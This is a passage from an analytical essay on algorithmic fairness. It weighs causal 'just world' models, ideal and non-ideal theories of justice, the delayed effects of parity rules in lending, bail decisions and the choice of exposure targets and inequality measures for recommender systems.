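The simulation is good evidence that these methods can recover a just world when the analyst has the right diagram, because the researchers built that world and could check the results against it. The mortgage results are much weaker evidence. Nobody knows the just-world outcomes for Wisconsin, so the test labels came from the same correction as the training labels. That correction gave Black applicants the white applicants' approval rate, which largely explains the near-equal scores on the fairness measures.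 The labels also represented the lender's decision, not repayment. A bank can't infer from high accuracy on such labels how many borrowers will repay in the world as it is.

### Measuring the distance between the two worlds

Even someone who would never make decisions with just-world predictions might want to know how far they are from the real ones. Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues (2025), in *Privilege Scores*, subtract one from the other:

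privilege score = real-world prediction − just-world prediction

Ana's score is 20 − 38 = −18 points. Correcting her experience accounts for 12 of these points, and experience does not explain the other 6. The paper calculates the contribution of every path in the diagram this way, averaging over the possible orders of correction, and adds confidence intervals.

In mortgage data from Louisiana, the average score of non-white applicants was −24.9 points. About 18 of these points did not come through the loan's amount, its purpose or the applicant's debts. Direct discrimination could explain them, as could a factor the model left out, such as credit history. After the researchers adjusted for the other features, the racial gap in scores was 22 points in Louisiana, 10 in Wisconsin and 4 in New York county. Black law students' predicted chance of passing the bar exam was 14.9 points lower than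 in the modelled just world, but here most of the difference, 11.1 points, came through their scores on the law school admission test.

This breakdown is probably the most useful part of the approach for an organisation that has not yet chosen a target, because it shows where a gap arises. If most of the gap arises through one test, changing how the system ranks people will not change that source. But the breakdown, like the predictions, depends on the diagram.

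### Whose diagram, and which arrows?

Many causal models can fit the same data, as the recruiters' clicks showed. Kusner and colleagues concede that even experiments don't single out one model, and that the untestable parts of any model are conjectures. The choice of model can greatly affect decisions. In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) gave two simulated credit officers the same German loan data but causal models that differed by a single arrow. The gap between groups in the rate of positive decisions was 59 percentage points under one model and 17 under the other, and the officers disagreed about 21.7% of the applicants.

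One reply is to test how much an error in the diagram matters. *Privilege Scores* did this by simulating data with an arrow that its diagram left out. The typical error in a person's score rose from about 11 to 13 points with the rank method, and from about 10 to 15 with fairadapt. That increase is fairly modest, though the diagram was small and only one arrow was missing. The error of around 10 points even with the right diagram is perhaps more worrying, since that is a lot if a loan depends on the score. Averages over a group are much safer to use than individual scores.

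Another reply, from Kusner and colleagues, is to require approximate fairness under several rival models at once. Álvarez objects to merging the rival models into one, because this treats disagreement as noise around a single true model, when people may hold different views of how society works. But some of these disagreements are about facts, and an experiment that varies the names on CVs can at least show whether there is direct discrimination.

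People who agree on the diagram can still disagree about which arrows to delete. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied to its graduate school. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the more competitive ones. Whether the university treated women unfairly depends partly on whether it is acceptable for sex to affect admission through choice of department. The same problem arises for Amina, the imaginary borrower in *Privilege Scores*. Her bank could argue that career choice is a valid reason to expect a higher risk, even if gender affects career choice.

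Bothmann and colleagues delete every arrow by default, arguing that many current laws don't distinguish between paths. Leininger and colleagues mention a version that keeps arrows people judge acceptable. By contrast, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes Condor, an audit that tests whether the protected attribute affects a ranking once "legitimate" features are held constant, so a ranking can pass even when large differences arise through those features. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue that anyone who uses counterfactual fairness must first choose which imagined worlds count and what makes one of them close to ours.

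On the recruiting site, deleting every arrow from sex in the causal model gives women 50% of the exposure, while keeping the arrow from sex to qualifications gives them 30%. The model usefully makes this choice explicit, but people still have to decide which arrows to delete.

### Can sex or race be a separate cause?

A deeper objection is that sex and race cannot be drawn as separate causes, with their own arrows, in a causal diagram. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, point out that causal diagrams assume modularity, meaning that an analyst can change one mechanism without changing the others. They compare sex with being Catholic. Believing in the resurrection is part of being Catholic rather than an effect of it, so it makes little sense to ask what Catholicism does once that belief is held constant. They argue that the higher number of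 men than women applying to study mathematics is likewise part of what sex means as a social status.

They also ask why discrimination by sex is worse than an admissions officer's private dislike of attached earlobes. They answer that sex goes with a pattern of careers, expectations and rank, and earlobes do not. That pattern is what makes sex discrimination distinctively wrong, but the diagram treats it as a set of separate effects. Knowing how a university would treat women if as many women as men applied to study mathematics may therefore tell us little about whether it discriminates in the actual world.

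Kusner and colleagues think it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex are causes. They treat "changing someone's race" as shorthand for a bundle of more specific changes, some of which researchers can make one at a time, for instance by putting random names on job applications. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) develop this into a fuller theory in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. They begin with an experiment in which CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more calls from employers than CVs with Black-sounding names. On their account, race is a higher-level description of many social and natural features, as red is of crimson and scarlet. A bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson object because it is red, even though nobody can change the object from red to blue without changing its shade. Likewise, race can cause worse treatment even though nobody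 can change it without changing some of the features that make it up. Researchers have to state which features those are, and others can dispute the list.

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, hold an attribute such as race fixed and ask what else would have had to be different for the person to get another result. If an employer hires anyone from the majority group but only qualified people from the minority, a minority applicant has one way to get the job and a majority applicant has more. This method shows unequal opportunity without imagining a change of race, but it doesn't supply a just-world outcome for a model to predict.

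Bothmann and colleagues' proposal also leaves everyone's sex unchanged, but it removes everything that sex affects, and what remains may not be sex as we know it. They could fairly answer that a just world is supposed to be different in that way. The harder problem is that they use men's figures as the standard. Some men have long, unbroken careers partly because women look after the children. If women's careers changed, men's might change too, and the third engineer of either sex might have five or six years of experience instead of seven. So Ana's 38% is hard to defend as a fact about what her life would have been, but easier to defend as a standard that society has chosen for treating her.

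### Equality by assumption

The fairness measures agree because the model assumes that groups have equal base rates. Leininger and colleagues say one can justify this assumption by presuming that differences between groups come entirely from past discrimination and flawed data. That presumption is close to the "we're all equal" worldview, and someone who rejects that worldview has no reason to accept the fair labels or any accuracy measured on them.

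The best reply is that treating groups as equal can be a decision about responsibility for their differences, whatever first caused them. This works well for schooling or pay but badly for breast cancer, which is far more common in women for reasons unrelated to injustice. A screening programme that removed the effect of sex would waste places. Bothmann and colleagues' method can handle such cases because its users decide which attributes to protect in each task, but they have to base that decision on something outside the method.

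The causal model may add little if the answer is to delete every arrow. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that an algorithm that satisfies parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. On several data sets, two simple methods that kept people's order within each group beat three counterfactual ones on fairness, accuracy and speed. Ricardo Silva, a co-author of *Counterfactual Fairness*, rejected the equivalence in a 2024 paper, which Leininger and colleagues cite for the point that counterfactual fairness need not produce equality between groups. The recruiting site doesn't need to settle that dispute. If it wants to remove every effect of sex, it could give women half of the exposure, keep the order within each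 group, and get nearly the same list without a causal diagram. The diagram becomes useful when the site wants to correct some effects of sex and leave others in place.

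## Should an algorithm aim at the ideal or at repairing particular wrongs?

An algorithm can aim at an ideal taken from a model of a just world, but political philosophers disagree about whether such an ideal is a sensible guide to what to do in an unjust one. Ideal theory starts from a picture of a perfectly just society, while non-ideal theory starts from actual injustices and their causes. On the recruiting site, an ideal theorist might ask what share of attention women would get in a just society and adjust the list to move closer to that share. A non-ideal theorist would ask why recruiters pass over qualified women and who could stop it.

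### Two ways to reason about justice

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is the standard work of ideal theory. Rawls asked which principles would govern a society in which nearly everyone did what justice requires. One is the difference principle, which Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, summarise as requiring that social and economic inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls thought such principles let us measure existing injustice "by the extent of the deviation from perfect justice".

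Amartya Sen objected that a description of the perfect society doesn't tell us which of two imperfect options is better, because each may fall short of it in a different way. Charles Mills argued in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005) that theorists who leave oppression out of their starting assumptions tend to overlook it, which suits the people who benefit from oppression.

Elizabeth Anderson's *The Imperative of Integration* (2010) adds that applying an ideal directly can lead to the wrong policy. Even if a just society would ignore race, ending race-conscious policies now could leave the effects of past discrimination in place and move society further from that ideal. Anderson recommends starting from a problem that people reasonably complain about, finding its causes, and working out who ought to change them.

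### Fairness measures as small ideals

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that most research on fair algorithms is small-scale ideal theory. Researchers choose an ideal, such as that ethnicity should make no difference to a decision, turn it into a measure of the gap between groups, and adjust the algorithm until the gap shrinks. Bothmann and colleagues' "fictitious, normatively desired" world fits this description well. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that this method leads researchers to neglect injustices and suggest misguided remedies, and that it fails to show who is responsible.

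A fairness measure can miss a wrong entirely. A judge who refuses parole to every defendant, whatever the facts of the case, passes any test of equal treatment and wrongs all of them. An employer who marks down short or heavy workers can pass a test that compares people only by sex and ethnicity. Even when a measure detects a gap, it may treat very different gaps alike. At American universities, the gap between East Asian and white students arose despite discrimination against Asian Americans, while the gap between white and Black students arose because of discrimination against Black Americans. Both gaps violate demographic parity, which would call for the same correction in each case.

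The example of a misguided remedy comes from a study by Lipton and two other colleagues of admissions to a graduate programme in computer science. The algorithm had to admit men and women at equal rates without using their sex as an input. It favoured applicants with traits more common among women, such as an interest in human-computer interaction, and marked down applicants in male-dominated fields such as machine learning, including the women in those fields.

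Suppose that sex affects schooling and schooling affects hiring. A gap in job offers between men and women does not show how much of the problem the employer caused or how much the employer should correct. An ideal that assumes everyone else does their duty gives the employer little guidance when the schools have not done theirs.

These charges are strong against anyone who treats parity as proof of justice, and some companies have come close to doing so. The hiring platform Pymetrics, for example, advertised its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" on the strength of demographic parity alone. The charges are weaker against someone who treats a disparity as a reason to investigate further, a use of the measure that Fazelpour and Lipton accept. Causal methods can also partly explain a gap by showing how much of it runs through schooling. Non-ideal theory has no general rule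 for dividing responsibility either. Under that theory, the employer should investigate, but the employer and the schools could agree on every fact and still dispute who should act.

The label "ideal theory" also fits the method of this research better than its content. Rawls's difference principle permits unequal shares if they benefit the worst-off, so a strict follower of Rawls would have no reason to insist on parity everywhere.

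### Can anyone judge a repair without an ideal?

Designers can repair some wrongs without a complete theory of justice. If recruiters open a profile less often because it has a woman's name on it, the site's designers can know that this is wrong without knowing how many engineers would be women in a perfect society.

Other choices are harder. Suppose the site can either hide names from recruiters or promote engineers who are returning to work after looking after children, but not both. Both reforms respond to reasonable complaints. Someone who thinks a just society disregards people's sex will probably prefer hidden names, while someone who thinks it shares the burden of childcare will prefer the other reform. A reform can also make things better in the short run and worse later. If hiding names meant that the site stopped recording members' sex, the site could no longer check whether women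 were being passed over for other reasons.

Anderson keeps ideals but treats them as hypotheses about what would solve a problem. In the ideal approach, as Fazelpour and Lipton describe it, the ideal is the standard for judging practice, and no evidence counts against it. In Anderson's approach, people can try out an ideal and revise it if it doesn't deal with the complaints that prompted it. The site could test the ideal of ignoring sex by hiding names for six months and comparing the results. If qualified women still got few messages because recruiters were filtering out anyone with a career break, ignoring sex would have failed as a solution.

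This is persuasive as a way of testing policies, but it still requires values, because somebody has to decide which complaints are reasonable and what counts as dealing with them. Male engineers might complain about the career-break scheme, and the site can't determine from an experiment how much weight their complaint deserves. Anderson's approach is still useful because people can often agree that a particular wrong has shrunk while disagreeing about what a perfect society would look like.

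### How a parity rule can harm the group it favours

Lending shows why it matters to test an ideal in practice. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what loans do to borrowers afterwards. In their simulations, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is:

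75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is positive only when p is above two-thirds. If the bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, it profits only when p is above 80%. A bank that maximises profit is then more cautious than its borrowers need it to be, so its loans raise scores on average.

The following invented example uses those numbers. A smaller group has 100 applicants: 20 with a 90% chance of repaying, 20 with a 70% chance and 60 with a 50% chance. A larger group has 1,000 applicants: 800 with a 90% chance and 200 with a 50% chance. Without intervention, the bank lends only to people with a 90% chance, so it lends to 20% of the smaller group and 80% of the larger one.

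Now a parity rule requires equal lending rates. The bank could meet it by cutting the larger group's rate to 20%, but it would lose 600 good customers. It makes more money by raising the smaller group's rate to 80%, which means lending to 40 people with a 50% chance of repaying, who would each lose 37.5 points on average. The table gives the average change in score across the smaller group. The last column also assumes that an applicant loses 50 points when refused.

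| Loans to the smaller group | If a refusal has no effect | If a refusal costs 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20, the most profitable number | +10.5 | −29.5 |
| 40, everyone with at least a 70% chance | +12.0 | −18.0 |
| 80, the number under parity | −3.0 | −13.0 |

In the middle column, the parity rule leaves the group it favours worse off than if the bank had made no loans at all. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of harm in data based on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Parity lowered Black borrowers' average score when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when the ratio was ten to one, presumably because the bank was then lending so cautiously to everyone. A rule that equalised lending rates only among people who would repay did not lower their average score in either case.

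They suggest aiming more directly at raising the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible, while capping the bank's loss of profit. In the example, that means 40 loans. The extra 20 loans cost the bank the profit from 10 repaid loans, while parity costs it the profit from 70.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the bank's estimates are right. If the people it rates at 50% really have a 70% chance, parity raises the group's average score by 15 points, and Liu and colleagues show more generally that parity is less likely to do harm when a bank underestimates a group. The second is that a refusal does nothing to the applicant. Liu and colleagues defend this by saying that a refused application affects a credit score little compared with a default. That seems fair for the score, but a refusal may do much more damage to someone's life, for instance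 if the loan would have paid for training. In the last column of the table, parity becomes the best of the three policies.

*Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) later simulated a longer period and found that demographic parity temporarily harmed the advantaged group but eventually left both groups better off. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) re-ran the lending model with a 50-point penalty for refusals. They gave a weight between 0 and 1 to fairness, defined as lowering the refusal rate of whichever group had the higher one. For every weight below about 0.19, some higher weight was better for the lender or for that group and worse for neither, because borrowers just below the bank's usual cut-off often repaid and came back as better customers. At a weight of 0.19, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from a score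 of about 655 to about 580, while the cut-off for white applicants did not change.

The lender no longer benefited when fairness was defined as closing the gap between the groups, because it then also refused more white applicants who would have repaid. So it matters whether a fairness rule helps the worse-off group or only equalises the groups, which is the distinction behind Rawls's principle.

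Valdrighi and colleagues also found that accuracy can be a misleading way to judge such policies. In one test, loans could lower scores but never raise them. As the lender approved more Black applicants, more of them defaulted and their scores fell. The lender's measured accuracy improved because it could then refuse people whom its own loans had made less creditworthy, and those refusals counted as correct.

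### Judging a rule by its results

Because fairness rules can backfire, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* for choosing policies by their consequences. They use diabetes screening as an example. Earlier research suggests that patients benefit from screening if their risk of diabetes is above 1.5%. In a survey of 18,000 Americans, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients were above that level. To screen 85% of each group, doctors would have to lower the threshold to about 1% for white patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Some white patients would then have tests that were not worth the trouble, and some Asian patients would miss tests that would probably help them. Hiding ethnicity from the model would cause similar errors, with nearly 14% of Asian patients wrongly missing screening and about 9% of white patients having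 it unnecessarily.

Parity looks especially bad here because blood tests measure diabetes fairly well and screening one person does not prevent screening another. The choice is less clear when money is short. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues imagine a city that pays for rides to court, since people who miss a hearing can end up in jail. In this city, Black residents live further from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. With a fixed budget, the city could get 730 more people to court if about 30% of the rides went to Black residents, or 710 more if half the rides did. In a survey of 144 Americans, only 19% chose the policy that got the most people to court.

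In *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021), policymakers state such preferences as a formula, which in simplified form is:

value of a policy = average value of its results − λ × differences in spending between groups

The number λ sets how much equal spending matters, and the computer then looks for the policy with the highest value. With λ at zero and a budget of $80,000, the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. A higher λ narrows the gap but causes some additional missed hearings.

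This method shows what we give up with each choice, which is an advantage over imposing a parity rule without examining its effects. It still needs some ideal, because the data don't determine λ. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) is favorable to the approach but describes estimating the effects of decisions and learning people's preferences as considerable practical challenges. The lending example shows how serious the first problem can be, since a different guess about refusals moved parity from the worst of the three policies to the best.

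Some people also object on principle to doctors using a patient's ethnicity at all, or fear that doing so encourages belief in innate racial differences. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider this view defensible, as long as people who hold it acknowledge the harm to patients. Another weakness is that an optimiser chooses only from the list of options it is given. For example, judges could stop jailing people for missing a hearing, but changing λ would not add that option to the list.

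### Relational equality and the defendant who stays in jail

Some writers think justice requires more than parity, and that an algorithm should treat a disadvantaged group more favourably. Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, argues this about the scores that American courts use to decide whom to jail before trial. Zhang relies on Anderson's theory of relational equality, which holds that the point of equality is for people to be able to relate to each other as equals. That requires certain basic capabilities, such as having food and shelter, choosing an occupation, and taking part in public life without stigma.

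People jailed before trial can lose their jobs and homes, and they are more likely to plead guilty. Zhang argues that the harm is greater in neighbourhoods where many people are already in jail, because families lose income and the networks through which people find work break down. Many of these neighbourhoods are mostly Black. So even if an algorithm wrongly flagged 20% of harmless defendants in each racial group, its mistakes would do more harm to Black communities. Zhang concludes that courts should slightly lower Black defendants' scores, even if the arrest data were free of bias.

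One worry is that releasing more defendants would endanger the public. Zhang replies that detaining low-risk people seems to make them more likely to offend later, and that in Washington, D.C., only 1% of defendants released before trial were re-arrested for a violent crime. But that figure covers only people the courts already release, and those released because of a lower score may be riskier. Any extra crime would also largely harm the neighbourhoods the policy is meant to help.

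The objection from fairness to individuals is harder to answer. Two defendants could have the same record and pose the same risk, yet the white one would stay in jail while the Black one went home. Zhang answers that treating like cases differently can be just when the consequences differ. But by that reasoning, the score should depend on the defendant's neighbourhood rather than race. A white defendant from a street where many residents are in jail would have the same claim to a lower score, and a Black defendant from a prosperous suburb would have a weaker one. Zhang partly accepts this, noting that the details should depend on local incarceration rates and that the argument may extend to other communities.

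The objection is also weaker than it seems, because a court can release one defendant without detaining another. The white defendant is no worse off than before and can complain only that the other defendant was treated better. A court could resolve that complaint by releasing both, and Zhang accepts that abolishing pre-trial detention may be the fairest policy.

### Substantive fairness and reparation

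Ben Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) proposes a move from formal to substantive fairness. Formal fairness concerns only the decision procedure, and common measures of it conflict whenever base rates differ between groups. Substantive fairness also concerns the social conditions that produced the difference and how the decision will affect people. In bail decisions, a court using this approach might ask why a high risk score should lead to jail rather than a reminder of the court date or a ride to court. Fazelpour and Lipton interpret the conflict between measures similarly. They find it unsurprising that a single decision-maker cannot remove every disparity at once by changing its predictions, since those predictions are all it controls.

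But the people who run the algorithm often lack the power to make such reforms. A judge who must decide tomorrow whether to hold someone still needs a threshold, and the measures conflict as much as before. Organisations can also claim to meet a broad standard more easily than a numerical one, because nobody can say exactly when they have failed to meet the broad one.

Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang go further in *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021). They want algorithms that undo harm to groups that earlier systems disadvantaged, and they think it is sometimes better not to use an algorithm at all. The word "reparation" suggests what philosophers call corrective justice, in which a wrongdoer makes good the loss of a particular victim. Tang and colleagues observe that research on fair algorithms has mostly concerned distributive justice, the sharing of benefits among everyone.

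Corrective justice is hard to achieve through a ranking. If the recruiting site gave women more than half of the exposure to make up for past exclusion, it would help women who became engineers anyway, not those whom schools had turned away from the subject. Male engineers, many of them young, would lose exposure although they had excluded nobody. Unlike the court, the site cannot prevent this loss by being generous to everyone, because the top of a list has a limited number of places.

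A supporter could reply that these men have benefited from facing fewer competitors, and that people sometimes have to give up advantages they gained innocently. This reply has some merit, but some men have benefited much more than others. A man from a poor school may have had fewer chances than many of the women ranked above him, and a rule based on sex alone would ignore this.

The case for reparation is strongest when an organisation can identify the people it harmed and pay for the remedy itself. The site's own model cut women's share of exposure from 20% to 15%, and the site could use its logs to find which profiles lost places. It could then refund those members' fees or pay for them to meet recruiters, without moving any other engineer down the list.

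## What share of attention should each group receive?

Every list the recruiting site produces gives women some share of the exposure, so its engineers need a target share whether the site works towards an ideal or repairs particular wrongs. The table applies the six main candidates for that target to the site and to the film ratings that Marras, Boratto and colleagues (2022) used in *Regulating Group Exposure for Item Providers in Recommendation*. In those data, women directed 10% of the films, their films drew 7% of the interactions, and a standard recommender gave them 5% of the exposure.

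| Target | Women on the recruiting site | Women directors in the film data |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for each group | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the catalogue | 50% | 10% |
| Share of the qualified pool | 30% | no agreed qualification |
| Proportion to relevance, judged by past behaviour | 20% | 7% |
| Share of the population | about 50% | about 50% |
| A floor for the worst off | at least the chosen minimum | at least the chosen minimum |

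The same rule can have very different effects on different datasets. Giving each group exposure in proportion to its share of the catalogue gives women half of the exposure on the site, where half of the members are women, but only a tenth in the film data.

### What each target assumes

Ekstrand and colleagues list four grounds that welfare economists recognise for calling a division fair. People may have a prior right to a share, deserve compensation for a disadvantage, or deserve a reward for what they contributed. The fourth ground is fitness, which means that a good should go to whoever can make the best use of it. Most arguments about targets appeal to one or more of these grounds.

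Equal shares suit groups that have the same right to be heard whatever their size. If a news app covers a referendum, the two campaigns can reasonably expect equal space even if one has far more members. Equal shares work badly when a group's size reflects how much it has to offer. In the film data, they would give the average film by a woman nine times as much exposure as the average film by a man. Some people would accept that as compensation, but an equal right to be seen isn't enough to justify it.

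A catalogue share gives every item an equal claim to attention. This is sensible in an open marketplace where the goods are of similar quality, but it fails when something keeps people from supplying items. If studios were reluctant to finance women's films, a 10% target based on those films' share of the catalogue would reproduce the effect of that reluctance in the recommendations. A catalogue share also rewards a seller who uploads the same product a hundred times.

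The case for using the qualified pool as the target rests mainly on fitness, and also on the idea that everyone who can do a job deserves to be considered for it. LinkedIn uses this kind of target when it ranks candidates for recruiters. It works well for ordinary hiring, where most people who meet the requirements could do the job. It fails if the qualification is a bad test, such as ten years of unbroken employment. It is also a poor guide when differences among qualified people matter a great deal, as when a patient wants the best surgeon for a rare operation rather than a representative sample of licensed surgeons.

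Exposure in proportion to predicted relevance can be defended on grounds of reward or fitness. It works best when someone can check relevance afterwards. If a plumbing site sends people with broken boilers to plumbers who then fix them, few of the other plumbers can fairly complain. Marras and colleagues include a version based on each group's share of past interactions, which aims to add no distortion to users' behaviour, and another based on each user's own history. Under the second, someone who had never watched a film by a woman would have a target of zero for such films.

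The population share rests on the idea that something meant to represent a community should look like it. For example, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for "person" in 52 countries, using each country's main language. About 90% of the results showed men in Hungary and Turkey, compared with about half in Iceland and Finland, and the results generally showed more men in countries with more gender inequality. For this search, any figure far from half is hard to justify. For engineers, the population share itself is harder to justify. If women got 50% of the exposure on the recruiting site but were 30% of the qualified members, the average qualified woman would get 2.3 times as much exposure as the average qualified man.

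A floor, or guaranteed minimum share of exposure, gives priority to whoever has least. Marras and colleagues mention the teaching site Udemy, which might want to guarantee new teachers some recommendations even though established teachers have more learners. This helps newcomers who would otherwise never get the chance to show that their work is good. But some providers get little exposure because their work is bad, and a floor protects them too. Even a small floor can take up much of the available exposure, since guaranteeing 0.05% to each of 1,000 providers commits half the total. A stronger version, called max-min fairness, raises the lowest share as far as possible. On its own, this would make all shares equal, so the platform also has to decide how much relevance it is willing to give up.

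How much justification a target needs also depends on the setting. Deldjoo and colleagues found no sign of public debate about whether recommending niche films is fair, while discrimination in job recommendations is widely discussed in public. A film service that favours new directors for business reasons probably owes less of an explanation than a recruiting site does.

### When merit comes from clicks

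Relevance is a much weaker basis for a target when the only evidence of it is clicks on earlier rankings. Even when recruiters treat everyone alike, women will get only 15% of the clicks if they get 15% of the exposure. If the site then sets their target share of exposure at 15%, they will stay there, just as they would have stayed at 50% if they had started with that share.

If recruiters are also prejudiced, women's share falls with every round. In the earlier example, 100 looks at qualified men's profiles drew 20 clicks, while 100 looks at qualified women's profiles drew 12. A woman therefore gets 0.6 times as many clicks as a man for the same exposure. If women's share of exposure is s in one round, their share in the next is:

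next share = 0.6s / (0.6s + 1 − s)

Starting from 30%, this gives 20%, then 13%, then 8%. The site can stop this decline by dividing clicks by exposure. Each woman then has a merit of 0.6 and each man a merit of 1. With 30 women and 70 men among every 100 qualified members, women's share stays at about 20%. But this share is right only if the recruiters were right to click on women less often, because the correction removes the effect of earlier rankings but not the effect of the recruiters' prejudice.

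There is evidence that people's judgements of relevance contain stereotypes. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, showed people sets of eight pictures and asked them to choose one to illustrate an occupation in a business presentation. People were more likely to choose a picture if its subject's sex was the more common one in that occupation, even after the researchers allowed for how professional, competent or attractive the person looked. A search engine that learned from these choices would rank stereotypical pictures as more relevant. Someone preparing a slide may have a fair reason to prefer a typical picture, because the audience will recognise it more quickly, but that reason doesn't apply to a recruiter filling a job.

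So the 20% target is hard to defend on the recruiting site unless evidence other than clicks supports it, such as performance at work or anonymously marked tests. The 30% target seems a better default. It still depends on a qualification test, but the site can check that test against how well people do the job.

### Measuring the distance from a target

A common measure of how far exposure is from its target is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is a group's target share and q is its actual share, then the divergence of the target from actual exposure is the sum over groups of:

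p × ln(p / q)

It is zero when every group gets exactly its target share. On the site, women actually get 15% of the exposure and men get 85%. With a 30% target for women, the divergence is:

0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.15) + 0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.85) = 0.208 − 0.136 = 0.072

The divergence depends on which distribution comes first, and it has no upper limit. If women got no exposure at all, it would be infinite for any target above zero. Marras and colleagues therefore prefer the Hellinger distance, the square root of 1 − Σ√(pq), which is the same in either order and always lies between 0 and 1.

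| Target share for women | Shortfall in percentage points | Kullback–Leibler divergence | The same with p and q swapped | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 15 | 0.072 | 0.061 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 35 | 0.337 | 0.270 | 0.27 |

The site's list is the same in every row, but its divergence is 37 times as large with a 50% target as with a 20% target, and it would be zero with a 15% target. A company can therefore report a very low divergence by choosing a target close to what it already does. The choice of measure also affects how bad the result looks, since the Hellinger distance grows only about sixfold between the first row and the last.

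These formulas make it easy to change the target without much thought. In *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a system that learns to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exposure providers receive and a target distribution. They use an equal share for every provider as the default target, but a platform can substitute another, such as a share based on catalogue size, depending on the context and its objectives.

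### Which shortfalls matter most?

People who agree on a target can still disagree about which method comes closest to it. Suppose ten engineers are equally well qualified, so each should get the same exposure. In list A, one engineer gets a tenth of the average and the other nine get 1.1 times the average. In list B, one engineer gets 2.8 times the average and the other nine get 0.8 times. Which list seems worse depends on whether someone worries more about one engineer being ignored or about one engineer dominating.

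The generalised entropy index, a measure from welfare economics, has a setting α that expresses this difference. If r is an engineer's exposure divided by the average, two versions of the index are:

α = 0: the average of ln(1 / r)

α = 2: half the average of (r² − 1)

Lower values mean less inequality. At α = 0, which gives more weight to people with very little exposure, list A scores 0.144 and list B scores 0.098, so list B is more equal. At α = 2, which gives more weight to concentration at the top, list A scores 0.045 and list B scores 0.180, so list A is more equal.

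Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, found such reversals in data on computer games, video-game products on Amazon and reviews of beer. They tested eight methods of spreading exposure on top of two basic recommenders, tuning each method to keep about 90% of the basic recommender's accuracy. Every test aimed to give providers equal average exposure per item. In one test on the beer reviews, FairRec scored 0.89 at α = 0 and ElasticRank scored 1.22, where lower is better. At α = 2, ElasticRank did better, with 1.56 against 1.95. Two conventional measures of inequality also disagreed, as the Gini coefficient favoured FairRec and Shannon entropy favoured ElasticRank. FairRec therefore suits a platform that wants to help breweries almost nobody sees, while ElasticRank suits one that wants to stop a few breweries from dominating.

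The order did not always depend on α. In one of the Amazon tests, a method called PMMF had the least inequality at all four settings. To see whether the reversals were flukes, Li and colleagues repeated one of the computer-game tests five times. Of 12 reversals between pairs of methods, seven appeared in all five runs, four in four runs, and one in only one run.

The results for the least visible providers are less reliable. At α = 0 the index is infinite if any provider has no exposure, so the researchers added a tiny amount to every provider's exposure. Changing that amount reversed the ranking of two methods. They also merged 614 breweries with fewer than ten beers each into a single provider, which could hide large differences among the businesses that setting α = 0 is supposed to protect.

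The index also separates inequality between groups from inequality within them. A target for women's total share doesn't cover inequality among women. For example, the recruiting site could give women exactly 30% of the exposure while three women got nearly all of that 30%. In the Amazon test where PMMF did best throughout, a method called CPFair had similar total inequality at α = 0. Most of CPFair's inequality was among sellers with similar-sized catalogues, while a good part of PMMF's was between large and small sellers.

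Li and colleagues also remark that changing the target can change how methods rank, but they kept the target fixed in their experiments and did not test this. Suppose, for example, that one method gives women on the recruiting site 22% of the exposure and another gives them 40%. If the target is 20% or 30%, the 22% list has the lower Kullback–Leibler divergence and ranks first, though only narrowly at 30% (0.017 against 0.022). If the target is 50%, the 40% list ranks first by a wide margin (0.020 against 0.188).

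### Do skewed pictures change beliefs?

When someone searches for pictures of engineers, a search engine could show the mix of people in the actual workforce or a fairer mix. Which is better depends partly on whether the pictures change what people believe.

Kay and colleagues asked people what percentage of workers in various occupations were women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people image search results with an altered mix of men and women and asked again. People gave the pictures a weight of about 7% in their second answers. At that rate, raising women's share of the pictures from 20% to 50% would raise the average estimate by only about two percentage points. People's first estimates were already fairly accurate, so they may not have had much to learn from the pictures.

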